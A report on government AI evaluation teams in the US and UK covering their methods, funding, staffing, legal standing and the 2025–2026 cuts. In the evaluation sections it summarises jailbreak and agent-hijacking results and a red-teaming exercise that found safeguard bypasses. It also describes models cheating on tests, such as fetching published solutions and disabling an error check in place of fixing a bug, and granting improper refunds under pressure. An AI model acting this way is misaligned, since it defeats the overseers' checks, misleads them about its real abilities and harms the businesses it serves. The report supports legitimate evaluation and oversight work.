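# Rebuilding government capacity to measure AI systems after evaluation teams are cut

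## What a government AI evaluation team does

A government AI evaluation team is a small technical unit that tests advanced AI models and tells the rest of the government what they can do. Several countries have set one up since 2023. The teams look mainly for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping someone break into a network or make a biological weapon, and for weaknesses in developers' safeguards. A government that cuts its team may notice little difference until officials need to know quickly whether a particular model is dangerous and no one in government can find out.

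### The American and British teams

The US centre is a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It opened in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, under President Joe Biden's executive order on AI. Its job then was to assess AI risks, publish safety benchmarks and convene a consortium of outside organisations, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said at the time that national security had served as a guise for censorship and regulation. In September 2026 an executive order required federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as TechRadar reported in *Elon Musk is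 renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. That autumn the unit became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

When the centre was renamed in 2025, its aims shifted toward foreign models and American competitiveness and away from safety in general. The 2026 renaming seems to have changed little besides the name, since the duties listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are close to those of June 2025. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and examines foreign models for backdoors and other hidden behaviour.

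The UK institute also dates from November 2023, when the British government hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Originally called the AI Safety Institute, it became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its stated mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Besides testing models, it researches ways to reduce those risks, including better safeguards and alignment (getting a model to pursue what its makers intend).

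### One evaluation, step by step

*CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published by NIST in September 2025, describes an evaluation by the US centre of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. The team tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

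The work normally starts with an agreement with the developer, because the models a government most wants to test are not yet on sale. In a March 2026 briefing, NIST (2026) listed memoranda of understanding with three leading AI developers. These give the US centre access to models before and after release, let the two sides share results in confidence, and waive the developer's terms of service. Testers need the waiver because they have to jailbreak models (trick them past their safeguards), which the usual terms would hinder. According to Republic World's *US Commerce Dept. Quietly Deletes AI Security Testing Deal*, the Commerce Department announced in May 2026 that Google, Microsoft and xAI would hand over new models before release, but later removed the announcement from its website.

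The US centre needed no agreement to test DeepSeek's models, because the company publishes their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with enough hardware can run them. The centre ran the models itself instead of using DeepSeek's own service, as Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. A model run this way can perform below its real level if there is a software bug or if it has been compressed too much to save memory. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US and the UK, recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large gap.

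Next the team decides what to measure. The International Network wants evaluators to settle the purpose first, then the exact ability to be tested, then the reasons for thinking that a given test captures it. The purpose of the DeepSeek evaluation came from President Donald Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which directed the centre to study Chinese frontier models, including how far they follow Communist Party talking points. That is why the otherwise technical evaluation has a section on political narratives. Using public benchmarks costs less than building new ones, but they become less useful as models improve and all the good ones score near the top. The questions can also end up in training data, which inflates scores. Keeping some questions private reduces the training problem, and the DeepSeek evaluation used both public benchmarks and private ones that the centre had built with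 universities and other federal agencies.

Building a test can be a large software project. One of the DeepSeek tests concerned agent hijacking, which CAISI defines as an attacker planting malicious instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. For experiments of this kind, CAISI wrote a simulated office suite from scratch, modelled on Google Workspace, and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. It also built a system that searches for attacks by repeatedly keeping and varying the ones that work, and measures how much effort it takes to break each model. NIST's reason was that standard security benchmarks often overstate how well a model resists an attacker who adapts.

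Testers next work on elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. A model that refuses a question or misreads the required format scores zero, even if it could have done the task. Testers therefore rewrite prompts, allow more reasoning time or more attempts, and record each change. They can go too far by tuning the prompts on the same questions that produce the final score, which the International Network counts among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests splitting the questions into three sets with no overlap: two to five for getting a feel for the model, roughly 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% kept unseen until the final run.

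Evaluators also choose how many attempts to count, and this can affect the score more than anything else. A model that succeeds 80% of the time on every task scores almost 100% if one success in five attempts is enough, but only about 33% (0.8⁵) if all five must succeed. The lenient rule is probably right for a question about hackers, who can keep trying, and the strict rule for an agent that handles customers' money.

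A raw score also needs something to stand beside. Human baselines help, because without one it's hard to tell whether 10% on a test is strong or poor. In the DeepSeek evaluation the yardstick was American models, and the main results were these:

- On software engineering and cyber tasks, the best US model solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1, the best of the DeepSeek models. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, Ticong gives the scores as 74% and 40%.
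- One US model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for a similar level of performance, across 13 benchmarks.
- Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow planted malicious instructions.
- Under a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the US models.
- DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the US models did.

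The jailbreaking gap is so wide that minor problems with the method seem unlikely to explain it. The cost result was less robust because it rested on one American model, and it didn't last. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 in April 2026, V4 was more cost-efficient than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model, on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI estimated that V4 was about eight months behind the leading US models in overall capability. Findings like these go out of date quickly, so a team has to keep repeating the tests for its results to be of much use.

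After the runs, someone has to read the transcripts, which record everything each model did. In a separate November 2025 study, CAISI searched its old logs with a language-model tool, had people check the hits, and found that models had sometimes reached the right result in the wrong way. On Cybench, GPT-5 fetched published solutions from the internet in three cases. GPT-4o was supposed to disable a server through a specific software flaw, but instead flooded it with random data until it stopped responding. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, was supposed to fix a bug that was triggering an error check, but disabled the check instead.

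Successful cheating was fairly rare on most of the centre's benchmarks, though failed attempts were much more common. Three successful cases in Cybench's 40 tasks could change a score by at most 7.5 points. Even if the same thing happened in the DeepSeek comparison, it would explain only a small part of the gap between 40% and 74%.

The team's last step is to report its results. Results for a model under agreement may go back to the developer in confidence, while the DeepSeek findings were public. One of the last assessments that CAISI, the US centre, published before it stopped was a 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI set its own results, with margins of error, beside those Z.ai had reported, though Z.ai had reported none for cyber abilities. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a model about four months older. The AI Security Institute,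 in its own tests, found GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro level with closed models released four to seven months earlier. The two teams cooperate on methods, so their findings aren't fully independent, but the similar results are decent evidence that both were measuring something real.

### Why a final score is not enough for agents

Many of these evaluation methods suit models that answer questions, but an AI agent searches, runs programs, changes records, and may take thousands of steps before it finishes. Sayash Kapoor, an incoming assistant professor at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Earlier methods checked only whether the final booking was correct, so the agent could pass even if it made a huge mistake along the way. An evaluator would find that mistake only by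 reviewing all the steps.

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined a similar case in τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark of 50 tasks in which an agent runs an airline's customer service desk, with a simulated customer, a database and a policy document. They looked at 13 models, counting a task as passed only if all five attempts succeeded. After reading the logs, they judged half of the tasks faulty: nine had answer keys that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Without those 25 tasks, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

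Some of that rise comes simply from removing tasks with low scores. The two averages imply that the models scored under 2% on the faulty half, and the researchers began their search among tasks that nearly every model failed. Dropping tasks that were merely hard would also have raised the average. But the researchers also looked for tasks on which stronger models did worse than weaker ones, a pattern that difficulty alone would not readily explain, and they checked each question by hand. Their diagnosis looks sound, although "doubled" makes it sound more dramatic than it is.

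The logs also turned up failures that the score had hidden. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo looked roughly equal on the benchmark. When the simulated customer pushed for an exception to the rules, though, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times more likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. (This part used only 13 tasks, so the ratio is rough.)

Kirgis and colleagues argue that better benchmarks would not remove the need to read logs, because no designer can foresee every shortcut an agent will find. The US centre's experience with its own benchmarks supports this. They also argue that an evaluator on a fixed budget learns more from reading a few logs closely than from additional runs. This claim is harder to judge, because the cost of reading depends on how much of it language models can do reliably. People still have to check the models' labels, and they need to understand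 the logs to do so.

### The five parts of evaluation capacity

To run evaluations like these, a government needs five things, which together make up its evaluation capacity:

- People. A team needs engineers who can get the most out of a model, and specialists who can recognise a dangerous answer in biology or hacking. The UK institute has over 100 technical staff. The US centre, on about an eighth of the British budget, also draws on experts elsewhere in government through a taskforce it chairs, whose members include the energy and homeland security departments and the National Security Agency.
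- Test sets and software. These include private questions, simulated environments and tools for reading logs. Teams can share the software freely (the UK institute gives away Inspect, its framework for running evaluations), but a private question loses much of its value once it gets out.
- Computing. Kirgis and colleagues point to evidence that cyber agents keep improving as testers let them generate more text, across several orders of magnitude. A team that can only afford short runs will underestimate what a model can do.
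- Access. The team needs to reach models before release, sometimes with the safeguards switched off, and needs permission to attack them.
- Authority. This covers the legal mandate to test, and whatever power the government has to make developers cooperate or to act on the results.

Authority is the weakest of the five in both countries. The Associated Press draws a comparison with the US road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national safety standards. Neither AI team has a role like that. The US centre works through voluntary agreements, and its list of duties includes no power to approve, delay or ban a model. The UK institute is a research organisation and does not license models either. Both test and advise, and a developer, minister or customer then decides whether to act on the results. After the DeepSeek report warned of serious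 security weaknesses, anyone could still download the models.

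## How evaluation teams are funded, staffed and closed

Published figures for the US centre's annual budget range from $10 million to $28 million, mostly because people count different stages of the same funding process.

### From request to spending plan

*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes the annual budget process. NIST sends a request to its parent, the Commerce Department, which sends a version on to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The president then sends Congress a single budget request. The House and Senate appropriations committees each write a spending bill and amend it in a meeting called a markup. The two chambers agree on one text and the president signs it. After that, NIST still needs a spending plan, which the executive branch reviews. The fiscal year starts on 1 October and is named after the year in which it ends, so fiscal 2027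 began in October 2026. In June 2026, NIST had three budgets in progress: the spending plan for 2026, the markups for 2027 and early planning for 2028.

Congress can give an agency more than the president requests. For 2026, President Trump requested $707.2 million for NIST's laboratory research, $150 million less than the year before. Congress gave $843.9 million, according to Gates and Szakal's earlier slides from March.

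Congress finished that law in January 2026, more than three months into the fiscal year it funded. The centre's share appears in the joint explanatory statement, which accompanies the law and divides up its larger sums. The statement, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, requires NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, and allows "up to" $10 million for expanding that work through the centre. NIST could therefore have given the centre $6 million and still complied.

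### Reconciling the American figures

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $10 million | The most the centre could get from the 2026 appropriation |
| About $15 million | The same, plus one year's share of a $10 million loan |
| $11 million | NIST's starting point for its 2027 request |
| $27 million | The $11 million plus a requested expansion of $16.053 million |
| $28 million | The $27 million plus, probably, $0.947 million of routine adjustments |

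The appropriation was $10 million in each of fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects across the federal government. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, spreads the loan over fiscal 2025 and 2026 and estimates that it provided about $15 million for 2026. The loan was officially for testing models and helping federal agencies adopt AI securely, a narrower purpose than the centre's present list of duties. It was temporary, so the centre probably lost about a third of its money when fiscal 2026 ended in September, unless NIST replaced it from another source.

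The $11 million base is harder to explain, since Congress had allowed only $10 million. NIST's AI work as a whole has a similar gap, $56 million against the minimum of $55 million, so the two gaps may have the same cause.

The $27 million and $28 million figures seem to differ because of accounting. Gates and Szakal show the centre growing from $11.0 million to $28.0 million, which assigns it the whole $17.0 million increase for AI. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for a July hearing, separates out $0.947 million of adjustments to the existing base and reaches $27 million.

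The committee says about $11 million of the expansion, separate from the base $11 million, would go to evaluating American and foreign systems. Another $5 million would pay for research and for publishing evaluations of frontier models. The administration made this request in April 2026. In June it stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

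### Where the 2027 money stands

As of early December 2026, Congress has not granted the increase. In September Trump signed a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps most programmes at their 2026 levels until 11 December, as The Trucker reported in *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). By late November the House had passed three of the twelve regular spending bills and the Senate none, according to *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Akin. The Senate Appropriations Committee did not release its bill for the Commerce Department, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), until 12 November, and that text was still a draft for markup.

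Another stopgap looks more likely than a full-year law. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that OMB has sent Congress a list of exceptions for an extension to 31 March 2027, covering programmes that the administration thinks cannot manage for several more months on 2026 terms. Akin highlights several, including NASA's Artemis moon programme, military health care, munitions and submarines, but the centre is not among them. If the extension goes through on those terms, the centre will spend at least the first half of fiscal 2027 at its old funding level and without the loan. Democrats, who take over both chambers in January, would then help to settle the final amount.

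### Growth inside a shrinking agency

The budget request that would more than double the centre's money would also cut NIST's total funding by 53.8%, from $1,847.1 million in 2026 to $853.9 million. About $663 million of the 2026 total was earmarks, money that members of Congress direct to particular outside projects. Excluding earmarks, the cut is about 28%. More than half of that reduction comes from ending the Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a $175 million programme that supports a national network of centres for small and medium-sized manufacturers. Laboratory research, the account that funds the US centre, would lose about 14%.

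The centre can grow while NIST's laboratory budget shrinks because it is such a small part of that budget. Its current $11 million is 1.3% of the laboratory money, and $28 million would be 3.8% of the reduced total. By the House Science Committee's figures, AI would gain $17 million while quantum science would lose $28 million and biotechnology $19 million, a net loss of $30 million across the three fields.

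The House spending bill would squeeze the laboratories' budgets slightly more. It keeps the manufacturing programme but gives NIST research $725 million, which House Appropriations Committee Democrats put at $119 million below 2026. If the centre still got its full $17 million increase, the other laboratories would lose about $136 million, which would give other NIST programmes a strong reason to resist the increase. The centre presumably also depends on NIST for personnel officers, lawyers and buildings, so cuts there could slow its work even in a year when it is well funded.

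The centre also benefits from being part of a larger agency, because NIST's leaders could add to its budget themselves. IFP estimates that they can reallocate roughly 70% of the laboratory account, although the "up to $10 million" wording seems to limit this for 2026. IFP also points to a Commerce Department fund for one-off expenses. For smaller gaps, other agencies could buy evaluations from the centre or lend it staff. IFP regards these last options as piecemeal, and they would not come close to covering the $84 million a year it thinks the centre needs.

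### British money

Mint puts the UK institute's annual budget at about £66 million and reports that the institute got £240 million from the government in 2025. The two figures probably describe overlapping money. The £240 million would cover a little over three and a half years at that budget, so it looks like a multi-year settlement rather than one year's grant.

In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the British technology trade body techUK, lists it within a package of more than £415 million for AI security. Neither source gives the period the £120 million covers. Over three and a half years it would raise the institute's annual budget by about half, while over two years it would nearly double it. The package also pays for a biosecurity laboratory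 and a vulnerability centre, which may well compete with the institute for the same specialists.

Transformer reported in July that the UK institute had almost six times the US centre's funding. That is consistent with a US figure that includes the loan. With the $11 million base alone, the ratio is closer to eight, and the new £120 million will increase it.

IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on evaluation if it spent the same share of its government budget as Britain does. That figure seems a poor guide to what the centre needs, because testing a given model costs about the same whichever government does it. How long the money lasts may matter more. If the £240 million covers several years, British managers can plan a test suite or a computing contract well ahead, while American managers don't know how much money they will have in April.

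### Pay, hiring and probation

The UK institute has over three times as many staff as the US centre, by Transformer's count. The UK institute has over 100 technical staff, so the US centre probably has dozens of people. The 2027 budget request includes 34 new posts for NIST's AI work, and if most of them went to the centre, its staff would grow substantially.

Federal pay limits whom the centre can hire. The top grade of the General Schedule, the main US civil service pay scale, reached $195,200 in Washington in 2025. IFP estimates that such an employee costs about $350,000 in total, including benefits and overheads. At that cost, the 34 posts would take about $12 million, or three quarters of the requested expansion, leaving roughly $4 million for computing and other expenses.

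NIST can get around the cap by creating special senior scientific posts and by hiring through the excepted service, which covers federal jobs outside the usual competitive rules. A Senate bill from February 2026 would widen the government's power to hire AI experts, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. Even so, few government salaries can match a leading developer's. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that people able to test these models could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted the centre to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", in which they would spend time in government before moving on.

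Britain has the same problem with pay. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the UK institute with bringing top technical people into government on lower salaries than companies offer, and links this to the Civil Service Commission's work on urgent and specialist recruitment. Departments must normally hire civil servants on merit through fair and open competition, but the commission, which regulates this, can allow exceptions when a department needs someone quickly. Since both governments pay less than industry, pay alone can't explain the difference in size. The larger British budget must account for much of it, and quicker hiring probably helps.

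Early American recruits were also at a disadvantage because they were on probation. New federal employees serve a probationary period, usually one year, or two in many excepted-service jobs. During that time a manager can dismiss them with little process, and they have few rights of appeal. Probation is meant to let managers remove people who do the job badly, but it can also apply to experienced civil servants who have recently changed posts or been promoted.

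The centre was little more than a year old in early 2025, when the administration began dismissing probationary employees across the government, so hardly anyone could have worked there long. A government that wants to cut staff quickly starts with the people who are easiest to dismiss, and they are concentrated in its newest teams, however useful their work is.

### What each team rests on in law

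Congress did not create the US centre and still has not formally authorized it, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes. Trump revoked the Biden executive order behind the centre in January 2025, but his administration chose to keep it. The lack of authorization also let the administration change the centre's name and aims without a vote in Congress.

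The UK institute was also created by ministers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it has no legal power to make companies share their models, and that it would need legislation to gain one. It therefore depends on companies' goodwill. In September 2026 the White House asked leading American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. Its budget, several times that of its American counterpart, did not prevent the interruption.

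Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries, including France and Japan. The EU AI Office has firmer powers than either the British or the American team because it is part of the European Commission, which can demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them under the EU's AI Act. The office itself is less secure, because it was established by a Commission decision in January 2024 and a later Commission could reorganise it without changing those legal powers.

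A body set up by statute is harder to close because closing it takes another statute. In the United States, that requires a majority in both chambers, usually 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and the president's signature. The commerce secretary could close the US centre without a new statute, and opponents would have few chances to stop it.

Annual spending laws give the centre some protection even without a statute of its own. Under the 2026 law, agencies need approval from Congress to cut more than 5% of a programme's staff or funding, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*. Federal Budget IQ adds that they must give 45 days' notice of layoffs. If the centre counts as a programme under this rule, cutting more than one or two people from a team of a few dozen would require approval. But lawmakers have to renew these protections in each spending law,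 and the 45-day notice gives them time to object but doesn't require them to.

The manufacturing partnership is a useful test of how much a statute protects a programme, because it belongs to the same agency and was set up by an act of Congress in 1988. The administration requested no money for it for 2026 or 2027. Congress gave it $175 million for 2026 and told NIST not to reduce the number of active centres, and the House bill for 2027 includes the same amount. The president could still try to end the programme, but the statute gave it a legal existence of its own when Congress decided whether to fund it.

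It is uncertain how much of this was due to the statute, because the partnership also has centres and client firms around the country, whose representatives in Congress have a local reason to defend it. The US centre has no comparable network, but it does have supporters in both parties. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill that would write the centre into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill would authorize $20 million a year, which is less than the president's request for 2027, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

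### Four ways a team ends

An evaluation team can end through dismissals, loss of funding, transfer of its mandate, or departures that nobody replaces.

Dismissal is the fastest way to close a team, particularly while most of its staff are on probation. To remove longer-serving employees, the government normally has to carry out a formal layoff, known as a reduction in force. Managers then rank people partly by type of appointment and length of service, which again puts recent recruits at a disadvantage, even if they are the ones who know how to test the latest models.

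A team can lose its funding at several points. The president can request no money for it, Congress can drop the centre from its instructions, or NIST can spend less than the maximum. A loan can run out with no replacement. Money that Congress has granted may also never reach the team. In a "pocket rescission", the president asks Congress to cancel funds so late in the fiscal year that they expire before Congress acts. Akin expects the Democrats who are due to lead the two appropriations committees to insist on restricting this practice, which they consider illegal.

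A transfer of mandate may leave the office with its staff and budget but move the important work elsewhere. Something close to this has already happened in the United States. Transformer reports that the centre was only peripherally involved when the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, and when the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT 5.6. The centre seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the model went offline, but the results apparently had little influence on the decision.

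A formal move could do less harm than this if the staff, private test questions and developer agreements all moved together. Some lawmakers have considered putting the centre in the Department of Energy, War or State. The harm would depend largely on whether staff were willing to go and developers would give the new department the same access.

The last route, departures without replacement, is the hardest to notice because it doesn't require anyone to decide to close the team. Suppose a centre has 40 people on two-year tours of duty, with start dates spread evenly, so that 20 leave each year. A one-year hiring freeze would halve the team without any dismissals, and a two-year freeze would empty it. The tours that Kratsios favours may well be the best way to attract people from industry, but they make a team depend on constant hiring.

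A late budget can have a similar effect without a formal freeze. A manager who doesn't know how much money there will be after March may reasonably delay a job offer, and a candidate with an offer from a developer has little reason to wait.

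## What was cut or halted in the United States in 2025 and 2026

Over the two years after February 2025, the US centre lost several directors, an unknown number of employees and much of its freedom to publish. In that month, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it had looked likely to lose nearly all of its staff in one round of dismissals, but that didn't happen.

### The layoffs of early 2025

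The threat began on 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term. In a memo that day, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal personnel policy, suggested that agencies consider dismissing their probationary employees. Virtually everyone at the centre was on probation, according to *On the US AI Safety Institute*, an essay by the policy writer Dean Ball in Hyperdimensional. NIST could therefore have dismissed nearly all of the centre's staff by following the suggestion.

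The centre was also short of people who could argue for it. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced in early February that she was leaving. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had left at the start of the year to run the American National Standards Institute, and Trump had not yet named a successor.

On 19 February, Axios' *Scoop* reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people and that all its probationary employees expected to lose their jobs imminently. The 497 would have been about one in seven of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. They included 74 postdoctoral researchers and most of the staff of the CHIPS programme, which subsidises American semiconductor manufacturing and research (57% of those working on incentives and 67% of those working on R&D). Axios gave no separate figure for the centre, but wrote that the cuts meant it was "gutted".

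The word "gutted" seems to have been a reasonable inference from the number of probationary staff at the centre, and others drew the same conclusion. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, wrote the next day that the centre seemed to be effectively finished. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, warned that the country would lose the "eyes and ears" it needed to spot nuclear and biological risks from AI.

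In March, NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, Axios reported. None were technical staff, and 42 worked in the CHIPS offices. The total was about 15% of the number in the February story and about 2% of NIST's workforce. Axios doesn't say where the other 31 worked, so they could have included a few administrators or policy staff from the centre. But Ball wrote the same month that the threat to the centre "did not come to fruition".

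It is unclear why NIST spared its technical staff. OPM added a paragraph to its memo clarifying that it was not directing agencies to dismiss probationary employees. Howard Lutnick, who had just become commerce secretary when the layoff story appeared, had praised NIST's AI scientists at his confirmation hearing. Either may have helped. The February story may well have accurately described a plan that officials later dropped, but 497 is almost seven times the number of people dismissed.

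### Departures and a new mandate

Employees also left NIST by choice. In June 2025 CIO Dive, citing a May report, wrote that key staff departures and proposed budget cuts had raised concerns about the agency's capacity. The article covered NIST as a whole and gave no figure for the centre. A list of appointments that NIST (2025) circulated in June shows acting heads of finance, legal counsel, facilities, the communications laboratory and the office that coordinates standards. None of these offices tests AI models, but a small testing team probably needs the agency's lawyers and finance staff to sign agreements with developers or buy computing.

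On 3 June Lutnick announced the centre's first change of name, to CAISI. MeriTalk reported his promise that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards" and an assurance that the centre would keep commercial AI systems secure. The U.S. Department of Commerce kept the centre inside NIST and told it to work with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies on evaluations. It also told the centre to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This diplomatic duty is odd for a testing team, because it commits the team to one side of a policy argument that its findings could bear on. But the new mandate left the centre's security testing in place.

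The centre's consortium of outside organisations was silent for longer. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, the consortium started in 2024 with about 200 members and grew to about 280, but NIST never published records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments. In May 2026 NIST dropped "safety" from the consortium's name, invited new members and announced six working groups on subjects such as testing methods and chemical and biological security. Because the missing records go back to the Biden administration, outsiders cannot tell how much work the change of government interrupted.

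Within a year of the layoff scare, the same administration was giving the centre more work and recruiting for it. On 19 December 2025 the centre asked AI experts to get in touch, and NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* offered them federal jobs, guest research posts and other ways to take part. ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* reported that the centre was scaling up to carry out seventeen tasks from the AI Action Plan.

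### The unpublished red-teaming report

Another loss in this period affected NIST more broadly. In October 2024, at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, about 40 researchers spent two days red-teaming several AI systems, which means deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses. NIST ran the exercise through its ARIA programme with Humane Intelligence. The targets included Meta's Llama model, a tool for generating video avatars and a commercial AI security system.

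The researchers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. Llama, for instance, gave information about joining terrorist groups when users asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. The exercise also tested NIST's own framework for AI risks and showed that some of its categories were too vague to use. Developers could have fixed individual weaknesses without a public report, but other organisations using the framework would have found it harder to learn about its faults.

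NIST finished the report but never published it. Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that the agency held it back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. If they are right, NIST probably first decided to wait while Biden was still in office. A former NIST employee also said that publishing such studies had been "very difficult" under Biden. One participant suspected that the real reason was opposition to work on diversity. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

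It is well established that the exercise took place and that its report was not published, but all of the explanations come from people whose motives and access are hard to judge. The case is a poor example of the new administration's cuts, because officials seem to have censored themselves before anyone told them to. In July 2025 the AI Action Plan called for much the same kind of red-teaming.

### A director removed and an announcement deleted

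In April 2026 the Commerce Department brought in Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as the centre's director. He held the post for four days, according to Transformer.

Accounts differ on whether Burns had started the job and why he was dropped. A Commerce official said he was still onboarding when the department decided to "move in a different direction", according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). A June Wall Street Journal story, reprinted in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, reported that Burns was already leading the centre when the White House abruptly asked him to resign, and that some officials thought the administration's feud with Anthropic was the reason. The Washington Post, as summarised by MeriTalk, reported that the White House acted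 after realising that Burns had worked at Anthropic.

These accounts disagree mainly about who made the decision and why. They disagree less about the timing than they seem to, because someone can start a job before finishing the paperwork. The Anthropic explanation relies on unnamed officials, but several outlets reported it and the department offered no specific alternative. Chris Fall, who ran the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, replaced Burns.

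On 5 May, with Fall in charge, the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, preserved in a press-release archive, described the agreements as building on earlier partnerships, which the centre had renegotiated to match its new mandate. The agreements allowed testing in classified settings, and developers often supplied models with their safeguards reduced or removed.

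The announcement also put the centre's output at more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. This is the best available figure, though the public has never seen most of that work. It suggests that the team kept testing through the layoff scare and the changes of name and directors.

Later in May the announcement disappeared. Reuters found an error page at the link on a Monday afternoon, and the link later redirected to the centre's home page, according to Republic World. Neither the White House nor the Commerce Department explained the deletion at the time. The Journal's sources later said that White House officials had ordered the deletion while they finished an executive order on AI.

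Although the announcement was deleted, there is no sign that anyone cancelled the agreements it described. After the centre lost another director in July, Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* still listed all three companies, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, among those working with the centre.

### The halt to public reports

On 9 June the Journal reported that administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. The halt was to last while the government carried out Trump's 2 June executive order, which gave security agencies a larger role in testing. The centre continued to evaluate models and coordinate with other agencies, but the Journal's sources thought that losing its public work had put its future at risk.

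Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican like the president, objected in a letter to Cairncross and the White House science adviser on 26 June. He supported a role for the National Security Agency (NSA) but asked the administration to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". Budd argued that the centre's findings about DeepSeek had helped researchers and businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

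The halt turned out to be partial. These are the centre's main publications from the months before and after the instruction:

| Date in 2026 | Publication | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Model assessment |
| 17 July | GLM-5.2, from Z.ai | Model assessment |
| 23 July | Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, jointly with the UK institute | Preliminary model assessment |
| 16 October | Ten practices for handling incidents in AI training and testing | Guidance |
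| By 5 December | Measuring how far AI helps people with a task | Draft guidance |

CAISI finished its work on GLM-5.2 on 8 July, a month after the Journal's story, and released the results nine days later. The joint study, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), followed within a week. Both models come from Chinese companies. The instruction may have exempted foreign models, or officials may have approved these two individually. The administration had an interest in releasing the results, since both studies showed Chinese models behind the leading American ones.

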